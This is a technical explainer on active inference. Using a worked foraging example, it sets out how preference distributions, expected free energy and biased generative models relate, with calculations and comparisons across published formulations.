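# Preference distributions and biased generative models in expected free energy

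## What an active inference agent believes, predicts and prefers

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from computational neuroscience that engineers now also use to build artificial agents. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings, which it uses to infer what is happening and to predict the results of each course of action. It favours the course whose predicted results are close to what it prefers, but also gives some weight to how much it expects to learn.

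Most artificial agents that learn by trial and error get their goals from a reward, a number they receive after each action, but active inference agents don't use one. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022), each environment in reinforcement learning provides its own reward signal, while an active inference agent has its own preferences, which it brings to any environment. These preferences are a probability distribution over outcomes that assigns high probability to those the agent is supposed to bring about.

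The agent's beliefs are probability distributions too. Goals and beliefs therefore have the same mathematical form, and the form alone does not show whether they are two objects or one. The difference matters to anyone who builds such an agent, because evidence ought to change a belief and ought not, by itself, to change a goal. ("Belief" and "preference" here mean stored probabilities, in an animal or in a few lines of code.)

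### The model and its arrays

The agent has no direct access to the state of the world. It receives observations, o, and has to infer the hidden states, s, that produced them. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, distinguish the generative process, which is how the environment really produces observations and responds to actions, from the generative model, which is the agent's own approximation of that process. The approximation can be wrong. For a single moment the generative model is a joint probability,

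P(o,s) = P(o|s) P(s),

where P(s) is the probability of each state before the observation arrives and P(o|s), the likelihood, is the probability of each observation in each state. Once states change over time and actions influence the changes, the model also needs transition probabilities. The usual name for the whole structure is a partially observable Markov decision process: "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and the action, "partially observable" because the states stay hidden.

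A simple example is a foraging agent with one sensor. The hidden state is either food near or food far, and the sensor detects either a food smell or none. The sensor is right nine times out of ten. By convention, four lettered arrays hold the model's numbers.

| Array | What it holds | In the foraging example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Likelihood: the probability of each observation in each state | Food near: smell 0.9, none 0.1. Food far: smell 0.1, none 0.9 |
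| B | Transitions: the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | One matrix for each move the agent can make |
| C | Preferences over observations | Smell 0.8, none 0.2 |
| D | The probability of each state before any observation | Near 0.5, far 0.5 |

*pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a Python library for such agents, arranges A with one column per state, so that every column sums to one. B has a separate slice for each action, arranged the same way.

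A, B and D describe how the world is and how it changes, while C describes what the agent prefers. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) therefore groups A, B and D as the agent's "world model" and puts C among its value parameters. That paper also stores C as unnormalised log-probabilities, so entries of (1.39, 0) become preferences of (0.8, 0.2) after exponentiation and normalisation. A programmer who entered 0.8 and 0.2 directly would get an agent with preferences of roughly (0.65, 0.35), which are considerably weaker than intended. The meanings of the letters also vary between papers. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), C encodes prior beliefs about the paths that states take, not preferred observations.

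### One step of perception

Suppose the sensor returns "none". Bayes' rule turns the prior belief into a posterior belief, which takes the reading into account:

P(s|o) = P(o|s) P(s) / P(o).

The denominator is the reading's total probability under the model, summed over the states that could have produced it. Here it is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5. The belief in "food near" becomes 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.1, and the belief in "food far" becomes 0.9.

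Statisticians call P(o) the marginal likelihood or the model evidence. It measures how well the model as a whole anticipated the observation. Its negative logarithm, −ln P(o), is the surprise, in this case −ln 0.5 = 0.693. (Natural logarithms throughout.)

Two more quantities describe what the reading did to the belief. Entropy measures uncertainty:

H[P] = −Σ P(x) ln P(x).

It is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. The agent's uncertainty about the food falls from 0.693 at (0.5, 0.5) to 0.325 at (0.1, 0.9). The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

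KL[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(x) ln (Q(x) / P(x)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. It is 0.368 from the new belief to the old one and 0.511 from the old to the new. The first distribution supplies the weights, so when Q comes first, the divergence increases most where Q puts probability and P has little.

With two states, Bayes' rule takes one line of arithmetic. With millions of states the sum in the denominator can become too expensive to compute, and variational inference replaces it with a search. The agent tries out candidate beliefs Q(s) and keeps the one with the lowest variational free energy:

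F[Q] = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o).

Since the divergence cannot be negative, F never drops below the surprise, and it touches the surprise exactly when Q equals the true posterior. Written like this the formula is no help in practice, since it contains the very posterior that the agent is looking for. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, a tutorial and critique, explain why the search works anyway: the agent can score a candidate against the unnormalised product P(o|s)P(s), which it already has, and the best-fitting candidate is the normalised posterior. The same F, rearranged, is

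F[Q] = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o|s)],

where E_Q means an average weighted by Q. The literature calls the divergence complexity, the distance the belief has moved from the prior, and the average accuracy, how well the belief accounts for the observation.

In the example, an agent that ignored the reading "none" and kept its belief at (0.5, 0.5) would have zero complexity, but its free energy would be 1.204 because that belief fits the reading poorly. Moving to (0.1, 0.9) raises complexity to 0.368 but lowers inaccuracy to 0.325. The total, 0.693, equals the surprise, and no other belief gives a lower free energy.

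This calculation doesn't use the preferences (0.8, 0.2). An agent that hated the smell of food would have reached the same belief from the same reading. In the library that Heins and colleagues describe, the agent uses its preferences only when it chooses what to do.

### Predictions under two plans

D is the agent's prior at the first step. At each later step, as *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) explains, the prior is the previous posterior multiplied by the B matrix for the action just taken. The agent makes its predictions by repeating this multiplication for actions it has not yet taken.

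A plan, u, is a fixed sequence of future actions. Much of the active inference literature calls this a policy, but elsewhere a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Suppose the forager has two plans, each a single move to a new spot. Plan a leads to a spot near food with probability 0.8, and plan b does so with probability 0.5. The predicted probabilities of being near food and not near it are then (0.8, 0.2) under plan a and (0.5, 0.5) under plan b. These are the same wherever the agent starts, so its current belief of 0.1 doesn't affect them, though with most B matrices it would.

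Passing the predicted states through A gives the predicted readings. Under plan a the probability of a smell is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and under plan b it is 0.5. Together the predicted states and readings make up the forecast distribution, Q(o,s|u), which again does not depend on the preferences. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues construct this distribution from the current posterior belief, the transitions and the likelihood, assuming that the last two will hold in the future as they did in the past.

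The agent's preferences have a separate distribution, which Champion and colleagues call the target distribution and write as T. For the forager, T(o) = (0.8, 0.2), with smell listed first. Torresan and colleagues describe comparing the forecast with the preferences as comparing how things are with how they should be for the agent. In their account, experience revises the model's transitions and likelihood, but the designer has to fix the preference distribution in advance because active inference agents do not generally learn their preferences. The designer also sets the strength of the preferences. In Torresan and colleagues' terms, (0.99, 0.01) would be a hard goal and (0.8, 0.2) is a soft one. The agent ranks its plans by expected free energy, which depends on both the forecast and the preferences.

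### Goals as prior beliefs

The idea began with surprise, not with the separation in the example. Perception can lower free energy only as far as the surprise, because the observation has already happened. Action can lower it further by changing what the agent observes next. If the model gives high probability to observations that are good for the agent, then acting to avoid surprise is the same as acting to reach a goal.

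Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, tested this on the standard mountain-car problem, in which a car too weak to climb a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. They added artificial forces to the simulated landscape so that every trajectory ended at the desired parking place, and an agent that could not act learned these dynamics over 16 trials. They then removed the forces, froze the learning and let the agent act to cancel any mismatch between what it sensed and what it expected. Although they had given it no reward or value function, the car backed up the far slope, gathered speed and parked at the top.

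The agent falsely expected forces that no longer existed, and its engine supplied them. When the researchers added a gust of wind, the agent's actions cancelled the push and the agent never perceived it. When they lowered the agent's confidence in its learned expectations, it first rocked the car back and forth more cautiously, then wavered at the bottom, and finally stopped resisting gravity. The same set of numbers encoded both the agent's predictions and its goals, so weakening one weakened the other.

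In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) argued more generally that prior beliefs can specify any optimal behaviour that a cost function can. In their account, the agent expects its state transitions to minimise cost, and acts so that they do. They placed this argument in a line of work, going back to Gregory Cooper and Ross Shachter, that had treated the search for reward as inference from desired observations.

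In the discrete formulation in *Active Inference* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017), preferences raise the prior probability of plans that lead to preferred outcomes. They no longer distort the transitions, as the mountain car's training did. The paper still describes behaviour in the language of belief, as "fulfilling optimistic predictions".

### Two meanings of P(o)

The notation also stayed, and it has caused a lot of trouble. The 2017 paper's glossary defines ln P(o) as the log of the prior preference over outcomes, but in the paper's formula for variational free energy, the log of P(o) is the log evidence, where o is the sequence of observations so far. Parr and Friston (2019) went further in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, writing that the agent's preference "is the same as the evidence" for a model.

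For the forager, the model evidence for a smell before any reading is 0.5, but the preference for it is 0.8. The reading "none" therefore has a surprise of −ln 0.5 = 0.693 under the model and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 under the preferences. The larger value measures how unwelcome the reading is, regardless of whether the forager should have expected it.

Champion and colleagues conclude that the preferences are not part of the generative model, since the only distribution over observations that the model implies is its evidence. They also show what goes wrong when a derivation splits the joint probability P(o,s) into P(s|o)P(o) and then treats P(o) as the preferences. This step is valid if the preferred observations happen to match the predicted ones, but then the agent has nothing to strive for. Otherwise, the posterior P(s|o) must be the same whether it is computed from the agent's prior or from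 its preferences. If the likelihood is also the same in both cases, as is usually assumed, the prior over states must equal the preferred distribution over states. A forager whose prior over states is (0.5, 0.5) could then have no preference for being near food. Champion and colleagues find this problem in older presentations and credit the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston with avoiding it.

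An animal well adapted to its niche mostly observes what it needs to, such as a body temperature near 37 degrees. Champion and colleagues allow that evidence and preference might coincide for a system that has settled into such a steady state, but an agent that has to search for food has not settled. Some formulations also deliberately include preferences in the generative model. Heins and colleagues describe goals as a prior "in the generative model", and the 2019 paper by Parr and Friston contains one version with preferences outside the model and another in which they are an explicit part of it.

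Papers still use different notation for the preference distribution. Torresan and colleagues mark it with a star, P*, as does *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), while *Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference* (2026) writes it as a plain p(O). A reader who sees p(O) has to check whether it was computed from A and D or chosen by hand.

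## Computing expected free energy with a separate preference distribution

An agent that stores its preferences in a separate distribution, T, first infers the present state. To score each plan, it predicts where the plan will lead, compares the prediction with T (the only step that uses T), and adds a penalty for states that produce unreliable observations. It then converts the scores into probabilities of choosing each plan.

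### From a reading to a choice of plan

The first step, inference, uses only the generative model and the latest reading, and it gave the forager a belief of 0.1 in "food near". *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) sets out the whole discrete scheme, in which the agent repeats this inference for every plan, over past, present and future states together. Future states have no observations yet, so only the transitions and the beliefs about neighbouring steps constrain them.

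Next the agent rolls the model forward to get the forecast distribution. For a plan that covers the steps from t+1 to h, it is

Q(o,s|u) = Q(s_{t+1}|u) × Π P(o_τ|s_τ) × Π P(s_τ|s_{τ−1},u).

There is one likelihood factor for each future step and one transition factor for each step after the first. Champion and colleagues write the forecast as F(o,s|a) and the target as T(o,s|a), where a is the plan. The target is conditioned on a because they allow preferences to depend on the plan, although in most agents preferences don't. They define the forecast explicitly to prevent a common mistake. Bayes' rule relates the parts of a single distribution, but some derivations apply it to a combination of factors from two different distributions, the generative model and the approximate posterior, the second of which covers only states.

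The number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With four possible actions at each step, there are more than a million ten-step plans. Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) therefore let their agents consider only 100 to 400 randomly sampled plans in *JAXbounce*, a benchmark in which an agent slides a bat to meet a falling ball. A fixed sequence of actions also can't react to what the agent sees on the way. As *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out, a planner in a stochastic environment must represent how later actions would change after different observations.

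Now T comes in. The forager predicts a smell with probability 0.74 under plan a and 0.5 under plan b, and it prefers a smell with probability 0.8. The risk is the divergence from the predicted readings to the preferred ones. For plan a it is

0.74 ln(0.74/0.8) + 0.26 ln(0.26/0.2) = 0.011,

and for plan b it is 0.223.

The ambiguity is the entropy of the sensor reading in each state, averaged over the states the plan may lead to. It depends on the forecast and the likelihood, but not on T. The forager's sensor is right nine times out of ten in both states, so the ambiguity is 0.325 for either plan. If a swamp masked the smell so that the sensor was right only half the time, a plan certain to end there would have an ambiguity of 0.693.

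Risk plus ambiguity gives expected free energy, G: 0.336 for plan a and 0.548 for plan b. For plans of several moves, the agent adds up the scores of the successive steps. A softmax then converts scores to probabilities:

P(u) = exp(−G(u)) / Σ exp(−G(u′)),

where the sum runs over all plans. The forager chooses plan a with probability 0.553, which is barely better than a coin toss. Many agents multiply G by a precision parameter first, and with a precision of 10 the probability rises to 0.893. In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) the agent samples a plan from this distribution and carries out its first action. Kaul and colleagues skip the sampling and take the first action of the best plan.

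A programmer can check the separation by changing T and seeing what else changes. If the forager's preferences become (0.5, 0.5), the risks change, but the belief, forecasts and ambiguities stay the same. The scores become 0.445 for plan a and 0.325 for plan b, so the forager now favours plan b.

### Four formulas, two scores

Champion and colleagues collect four formulas for expected free energy from the literature. Two of them use preferences over observations:

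G_o(u) = KL[Q(o|u) ‖ T(o)] + E_Q[H[P(o|s)]] (risk over observations plus ambiguity)

G_o(u) = −E_Q[KL[Q(s|o,u) ‖ Q(s|u)]] − E_Q[ln T(o)] (negative information gain minus expected log preference)

The other two need preferences over states, T(s), or over states and observations jointly:

G_s(u) = KL[Q(s|u) ‖ T(s)] + E_Q[H[P(o|s)]] (risk over states plus ambiguity)

G_s(u) = −E_Q[ln T(o,s)] − H[Q(s|u)] (expected energy minus entropy)

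The first two are always equal. Within the forecast, Bayes' rule gives

Q(s|o,u) / Q(s|u) = P(o|s) / Q(o|u).

Taking logarithms and averaging over the forecast turns the left side into the information gain and the right side into the entropy of the predicted readings minus the ambiguity. For plan a this is 0.573 − 0.325 = 0.248. The risk is the expected value of −ln T(o) minus the same entropy, or 0.584 − 0.573. Adding the ambiguity to the risk therefore gives 0.584 − 0.248 = 0.336, the score from before. Plan b's score is 0.916 − 0.368 = 0.548. The forager would learn more from plan b than from plan a, but not enough to make up for the worse readings expected under plan b.

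This step does not require T to cover hidden states. The information gain uses only the forecast, and Champion and colleagues say this prevents a failure in which the agent stops exploring.

The names of the terms vary. Mazzaglia and colleagues call the expected log preference extrinsic value and the information gain epistemic value. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* defines the cost of an observation as −ln P(o|c), where P(o|c) is the preference distribution, and adds a bonus called novelty for learning the entries of A. Mixing terms from different formulas is a more serious problem. The agent in *BRAIN* (2026) divides a mobile network's capacity among its slices (virtual networks on shared equipment). It weighs the expected −ln P(o|C) against information gain, as in the second formula, but the paper calls the first term "risk" and links the information gain to ambiguity. A programmer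 who took those labels literally and added ambiguity to the expected cost would compute 0.909 instead of 0.336 for plan a, and the agent would lose its incentive to explore outcomes it can't yet predict.

To get from G_o to G_s, start with the observation version and add the quantity

E_Q[KL[Q(s|o,u) ‖ T(s|o)]],

the average divergence between what the agent expects to believe after each reading and what the target says about the state given that reading. It can't be negative. Together with the risk over observations it makes the joint divergence KL[Q(o,s|u) ‖ T(o,s)]. That divergence also splits the other way, into the risk over states plus

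E_Q[KL[P(o|s) ‖ T(o|s)]].

The last term vanishes only if the target's likelihood T(o|s) equals the model's likelihood P(o|s) in every state the plan may reach. Champion and colleagues assume this, which means that in each state the agent prefers the observations that state normally produces. Under this assumption, G_o is at most G_s. They need the assumption again for the last equality, to replace the ambiguity with the expected value of −ln T(o|s) and merge it with the preferences over states.

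For the forager, the state preferences that produce T(o) = (0.8, 0.2) through the sensor are (0.875, 0.125), since 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. With these state preferences, all four formulas can score both plans.

| Formula | Plan a | Plan b |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | 0.011 + 0.325 = 0.336 | 0.223 + 0.325 = 0.548 |
| Expected cost minus information gain | 0.584 − 0.248 = 0.336 | 0.916 − 0.368 = 0.548 |
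| Risk over states plus ambiguity | 0.022 + 0.325 = 0.347 | 0.413 + 0.325 = 0.738 |
| Expected energy minus entropy | 0.848 − 0.500 = 0.347 | 1.432 − 0.693 = 0.738 |

(The rows use rounded terms, so sums can look off by 0.001.)

The bound fails if a designer sets the two kinds of preference independently. Suppose T(o) stays at (0.8, 0.2) but the designer leaves the state preferences at (0.5, 0.5). Plan b then has no risk over states, and its state score is 0.325, below its observation score of 0.548.

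Mazzaglia and colleagues treat the two versions as approximately equal, assuming that the bound is tight. The bound is not tight for plan b, where the gap is 0.190 even though the forager's inference is exact. A perfect sensor would close the gap, because states and observations would then carry the same information. Champion and colleagues find the same condition in 2023 work by Friston and co-authors, which obtains the equality for systems with almost no random fluctuations.

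The gap can change which plan the forager chooses. Champion and colleagues reason that minimising the upper bound also minimises the lower score, but they leave possible differences in behaviour as an empirical question. Consider two more plans, c, which leads to food with certainty, and d, which leads to food with probability 0.7. The forager chooses c under the observation version, where c scores 0.362 and d scores 0.379, but chooses d under the state version, where c scores 0.459 and d scores 0.432.

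Plan c guarantees food, yet plan a scores better on both versions, which may surprise readers used to rewards. The forager's target is a smell 80% of the time, and plan c overshoots it by delivering one 90% of the time. In the other formula, plan c offers better readings but nothing to learn, because the forager already knows where it will be. A designer who wants the forager to take the certain meal has to sharpen T. With preferences of (0.99, 0.01), plan c has the lower expected free energy on the observation version, at 0.470 against 0.957 for plan a.

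### Preferences over states or over observations

Champion and colleagues consider it safer to specify preferences over states when an agent needs preferences over both states and observations. Any distribution over states implies one over observations through the likelihood, but some distributions over observations correspond to no distribution over states. State preferences also let the designer specify the goal more exactly. For example, a forager that prefers the smell of food gives the same score to a meal and to an empty wrapper that smells the same, provided it would learn as much from either.

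But to write down a preference over states, the designer has to know what the states mean. That is easy with two states the designer has labelled. In deep active inference, neural networks learn the hidden states from data, and one learned variable may mix several features of the world, so there may be no "food near" entry to assign 0.875 to. Mazzaglia and colleagues add that internal states need not have the same structure as the environment and can differ between agents. State preferences written for one trained network may therefore be meaningless in another. Observations keep their meaning across networks and are available before the agent has learned any states.

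Kaul and colleagues found a practical way around this for an agent that sees only images. They trained a neural network beforehand to convert each image into four readings: two coordinates for the ball, one for the bat and a collision signal. They then stated the preference over the collision signal, as they had for an agent that received the four readings directly.

### How recent agents specify their preferences

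The preference in *JAXbounce* is a Gaussian distribution centred on a collision signal of 1, and its variance sets how strongly the agent prefers that value. The signal peaks near 0.5 even when bat and ball meet perfectly, and a trial counts as a catch if the signal exceeds 0.4. The agent therefore never observes the value it most prefers, but this does no harm because it still prefers higher signals to lower ones.

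In most of their experiments, Kaul and colleagues also drop the information gain and minimise only the expected value of −ln T(o). Without the information gain, overshooting no longer matters, and the forager's plan c would score 0.362 against 0.584 for plan a. Such an agent treats ln T(o) as an ordinary reward.

A reward can also be converted into a preference distribution. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) do this in *Active Inference with People*, where they use expected free energy to choose which trivia question to ask a participant next. They make the preference distribution proportional to exp(r) for any reward r. Doubling the reward that corresponds to the forager's preference distribution of (0.8, 0.2) changes the distribution to about (0.94, 0.06). The scale of the reward therefore determines how much reward the agent will give up for a given amount of information.

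Gautheron and colleagues ran two experiments, in simulation and with 200 people. The first measured how much participants knew, so it had no preferred answers and used information gain alone. Their method needed 30–40% fewer questions than a fixed test. The second looked for questions that separate people with and without a college education, and its score included preferences. The method identified the best question up to three times as accurately as a fixed design. They keep the preferences outside the statistical model of the answers, but in a footnote they describe the method as inference under a "biased generative model".

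*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) uses the same exponential form but defines preferences over both states and observations. It describes these preferences as additions to the model and marks them with a hat, p̂, to distinguish them from the model's predictions. An agent with both kinds of preference needs the check on T(o) and T(s) described above.

A uniform target distribution expresses a preference for variety, even though it looks like the natural choice for designers who want to impose as little as possible. With a target of (0.5, 0.5), the forager's plan a has a risk of 0.120 because its readings are too predictable. The agent in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) has a uniform target over its location and energy level, except that running out of energy has low probability. In *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor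 Branching Time Active Inference* (2022), the designer can instead state preferences for some observed variables, such as an object's shape and position, and leave out the rest. For a variable with no stated preference, the target in effect equals the agent's prediction, so the risk is zero. A forager without preferences would score 0.325 on both plans and have no reason to choose between them, whereas the uniform target favours plan b.

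### The target distribution as a general objective

Champion and colleagues took the idea of an explicit target from a more general framework. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, start from two joint distributions over inputs x, which are the agent's observations, and latent variables z, which can be hidden states, model parameters, skills or actions. The actual distribution p describes what happens, including how the agent forms its beliefs and acts. The target distribution τ describes what should happen. The agent adjusts everything under its control to minimise

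KL[p(x,z) ‖ τ(x,z)].

Different choices of the target τ give many familiar objectives. If the inputs are fixed data and τ is a model with hidden variables, minimising the divergence is ordinary variational inference. If there are no hidden variables and τ is proportional to exp(r(x)), the agent maximises reward plus the entropy of its inputs, so it also seeks out rare observations. If τ includes the environment's dynamics as well as the reward, the entropy cancels and only expected reward remains. The target need not sum to one, which makes it easy to multiply a model by a reward. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments of its own.

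Including the latent variables introduces information gain. When the target links inputs to latents, the joint divergence splits into a preference term and a bound on the information that inputs carry about the latents. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) shows that the joint divergence is also an upper bound on the divergence between inputs alone. If the forager's target combines the model's likelihood with the state preferences (0.875, 0.125), the joint divergence equals the risk over states, which is 0.022 for plan a and 0.413 for plan b. The risks over observations are lower, at 0.011 and 0.223, as the bound requires.

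Expected free energy adds the ambiguity to this, so it penalises noisy states even when the target contains the same noise. Hafner and colleagues, including Parr and Friston, conclude that active inference agents settle into a smaller range of situations when some places are noisier than others. They also write that active inference maximises the probability of inputs under the model, while their objective matches the whole distribution. That contrast holds for an agent with nothing left to learn. The forager's lowest possible score, 0.325, belongs to a plan that reaches food with probability 0.875, which matches T exactly.

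The two approaches also organise the computation differently. An active inference agent typically scores every available plan and then infers states separately. Hafner and colleagues optimise beliefs and actions under one objective, without listing the plans. The agent's internal representations then change to support future exploration as well as to account for past data.

Their target is also the model the agent uses to interpret its inputs. They warn against assuming that future inputs the agent can influence already follow the target, since the agent would then have no need to act. The effect on beliefs about the present depends on how the designer builds the target. For example, the designer could keep the forager's likelihood and replace its prior over states with the preferences (0.875, 0.125). If the forager then used this target to interpret the reading "none", it would believe that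 food was near with probability 0.4375, when the correct probability is 0.1.

The other way, which Hafner and colleagues suggest for task rewards, is to multiply the whole model by a factor that depends only on the observation. With factors of 0.8 for a smell and 0.2 for none, the target again gives a smell a probability of 0.8. For a given reading, the factor is the same for both states, so it cancels and the belief stays at 0.1. The factor distorts the likelihood instead. In the target, the sensor detects nearby food 97% of the time and gives a false alarm 31% of the time when food is far away.

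## Writing the preferences into the generative model

Papers on active inference use the phrase "biased generative model" for several different constructions. All of them make preferred outcomes probable under a joint model of observations and states, but only some leave the agent's perception intact. They differ in which factor encodes the preferences, at which time steps it applies, and whether the agent also uses it to infer states. In the equations below, a tilde marks a biased distribution, so P(s) is the ordinary prior over states and P̃(s) is a biased one.

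### A biased prior over states

One construction keeps the likelihood and replaces the prior over states with the preferences:

P̃(o,s) = P(o|s) P̃(s).

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) shows that an agent scoring its plans against this model minimises the risk over states plus the ambiguity. The agent perceives normally if it uses the model only for scoring, but problems arise if P̃(s) also replaces D in perception.

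The forager's state preferences, (0.875, 0.125), then distort what it concludes from the reading "none":

P̃(near|none) = 0.1 × 0.875 / (0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125) = 0.0875 / 0.2 = 0.4375.

The whole difference from the correct belief, 0.10, comes from what the forager wants.

The error can change what the forager does. Suppose it can stay where it is or move to a spot that has food with probability 0.3. With the correct belief, staying has an expected free energy of 1.214 and moving has 0.822, so the forager moves. With a belief of 0.4375, staying has an expected free energy of 0.623, so the forager stays at a spot that is probably empty.

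How long the error lasts depends on how often the agent applies the biased prior. The agent applies D only at the first step, so a second "none" would lower the belief to 0.08 (the correct value is 0.01), and more readings would soon make the bias negligible. But if the agent uses the preferences as its prior at every step, instead of carrying the last posterior forward, its belief is 0.4375 after every "none".

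Some robot controllers have their goal written into the generative model. *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (2022) compares one of them with the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving system. The Kalman filter predicts the present state from the previous state and action. The controller's prior instead predicts that the robot will move towards its target, so its belief settles at a weighted average of the sensor reading and the goal. If a joint is at 20 degrees, the target is 60 and the weights are equal, the belief settles at 40 degrees. The paper's alternative puts the goal in a separate distribution over control actions, so that the belief becomes an average of the sensor reading and the predicted state. The two belief equations look almost identical, so a reader has to check whether the term averaged with the sensor reading is a goal or a prediction.

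*Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* (2020) describes the bias as intentional, because it makes the robot move, but lists several problems it causes. The belief is accurate only once the robot has reached its target, which is a problem if other parts of the system need to know where the arm is. When the controller learns the noise parameters of its position and velocity sensors, they settle far above the real noise and lose their physical meaning. The bias can also cause false alarms about faulty sensors. The forager would have the same problem if it learned its likelihood from its own beliefs, since it would treat almost half of its "none" readings as failures to smell nearby food.

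### A biased marginal over observations

Another construction splits the joint probability the other way:

P̃(o,s) = P(s|o) P̃(o).

The bias is now in how often the model expects each observation, and the posterior is the ordinary one. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) describes such a model as "only biased in its beliefs over observations". After the reading "none", the forager correctly believes in nearby food with probability 0.10, because its preference for smells doesn't affect what a smell, or its absence, indicates.

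The joint model still misrepresents the sensor. With the ordinary posterior from D and preferences of (0.8, 0.2), it has the same distorted likelihood as the target that Hafner and colleagues get by multiplying a model by a reward factor. A program that read the likelihood from a stored copy of this joint model would get the wrong A matrix.

A programmer also has to choose which prior over states to use when computing the posterior P(s|o), because the predicted states differ between plans. Plan a scores 0.336 if the prior is each plan's own predicted states, as in the standard calculation, and 0.408 if the prior is D. Plan b scores 0.548 either way because its predicted states happen to equal D.

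Millidge and colleagues call the biased prior and the biased marginal mathematically equivalent, although they say behaviour may differ. Their derivation uses the ordinary posterior instead of the posterior of the model with the biased prior. For the forager, these posteriors are 0.10 and 0.4375 after "none". The scores therefore differ too, as they did between the observation and state versions of expected free energy.

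Tschantz and colleagues trained agents that learned an ordinary model of the environment and used it to make predictions. The researchers treated reward as an additional observation and defined the preferences over it. On a version of the mountain-car problem that gives a reward only at the goal, their agent performed optimally after a single trial. It learned the real dynamics, whereas the car that Friston and colleagues trained in 2009 had to learn false ones to solve its task. The result is weak evidence about where a designer should put the bias, however, because the agents in the comparison differed in how they explored, and all of them observed the true state directly, apart from the reward, so they had few chances to misperceive it.

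According to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), the generative model "that figures in policy inference" includes a distribution P(o) over preferred outcomes, which one can treat as a marginal likelihood. The quoted phrase restricts this model to the choice of plans. A reader who overlooks it could easily take the sentence to describe an agent that expects to observe what it prefers.

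### A preference factor

A designer can also leave every part of the ordinary model in place and multiply by the preferences:

P(o|s) P(s) P̂(o).

A hat marks a factor that the designer has added, such as the preferences in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) adds such a factor for the states. It also rewrites expected free energy with a "biased" model in the denominator of a fraction. This model combines the preferences with the posterior beliefs the agent is still computing, so it changes as those beliefs change.

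The product is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. The forager's forecast gives a sum of 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644 under plan a and 0.5 under plan b. Dividing by the sum gives a proper distribution, but not one that matches the stated preferences. Under plan a, the normalised probability of a smell is 0.592 / 0.644 = 0.919, which is higher than both the forecast of 0.74 and the preference of 0.8. A factor of (0.8, 0.2) therefore multiplies the predicted odds of a smell by four, rather than setting a target of smelling food 80% of the time.

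Each sum is the average value of the factor under a plan, so it is larger for plans whose predicted readings are better. A programmer who normalises each plan's product separately and discards the sums can no longer use them to compare plans.

For perception, timing matters. A factor on the current reading cancels, as before, but a factor on a future reading does not. Suppose the forager has just read "none", plans to stay put, and infers its present state together with the next reading. If food is near, the next reading's factor averages 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If food is far, it averages 0.26. The belief in "food near" becomes

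0.1 × 0.74 / (0.1 × 0.74 + 0.9 × 0.26) = 0.24.

The forager's preference for smelling food at the next step has more than doubled its belief that food is here now. A designer can prevent this by inferring the present state first and adding the preference factors, including any on the present state, only for planning. Otherwise, with a prior of (0.5, 0.5), multiplying by a present-state factor of (0.875, 0.125) brings back the belief of 0.4375.

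### Generalised free energy

Parr and Friston compare two places for the preferences. In the version with expected free energy, the preferences are not part of the model of observations and states. They affect only the prior over plans,

P(u) ∝ E(u) exp(−G(u)),

where E(u) is a fixed bias towards particular plans. The array C enters this formula through G and appears nowhere else. In particular, the update for beliefs about states contains the likelihood and the transitions but not C. Parr and Friston therefore say that the prior over plans has absorbed the prior over outcomes.

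Such an agent believes it will probably choose a good plan, but it does not believe that a given plan will turn out better than the model predicts. Its overall prediction still depends on its preferences. Averaged over both plans, the forager expects to be near food with probability 0.666 if its preferences are (0.8, 0.2), and 0.641 if they are (0.5, 0.5). This difference is legitimate because the forager controls which plan it follows. A test for bias should therefore hold the plan fixed.

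The other version makes the preferences an explicit part of the model. For each future step,

P̃(o_τ,s_τ|s_{τ−1},u) ∝ P(o_τ|s_τ) P(s_τ|s_{τ−1},u) P̃(o_τ).

The prior over plans now contains only E(u). The product has the same form as the ordinary model with a preference factor, but Parr and Friston treat it as a single generative model and specify how the agent uses it. Future observations become hidden variables, about which the agent has beliefs. For past steps P̃(o) is flat, so the objective reduces to ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived. For a future step, the generalised free energy of a plan is

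KL[Q(s|u) ‖ P(s|u)] + KL[Q(o|u) ‖ P̃(o)] + E_Q[H[P(o|s)]],

where P(s|u) is what the transitions predict. The terms are complexity, risk and ambiguity.

The agent can now reduce expected free energy, which is risk plus ambiguity, by adjusting Q(s|u) to expect better states than the transitions predict. The complexity term penalises the difference. Under plan b, the transitions give a probability of 0.5 for being near food, but the generalised free energy is lowest when the forager assigns this a probability of 0.664. This adds 0.055 in complexity and cuts the risk from 0.223 to 0.076.

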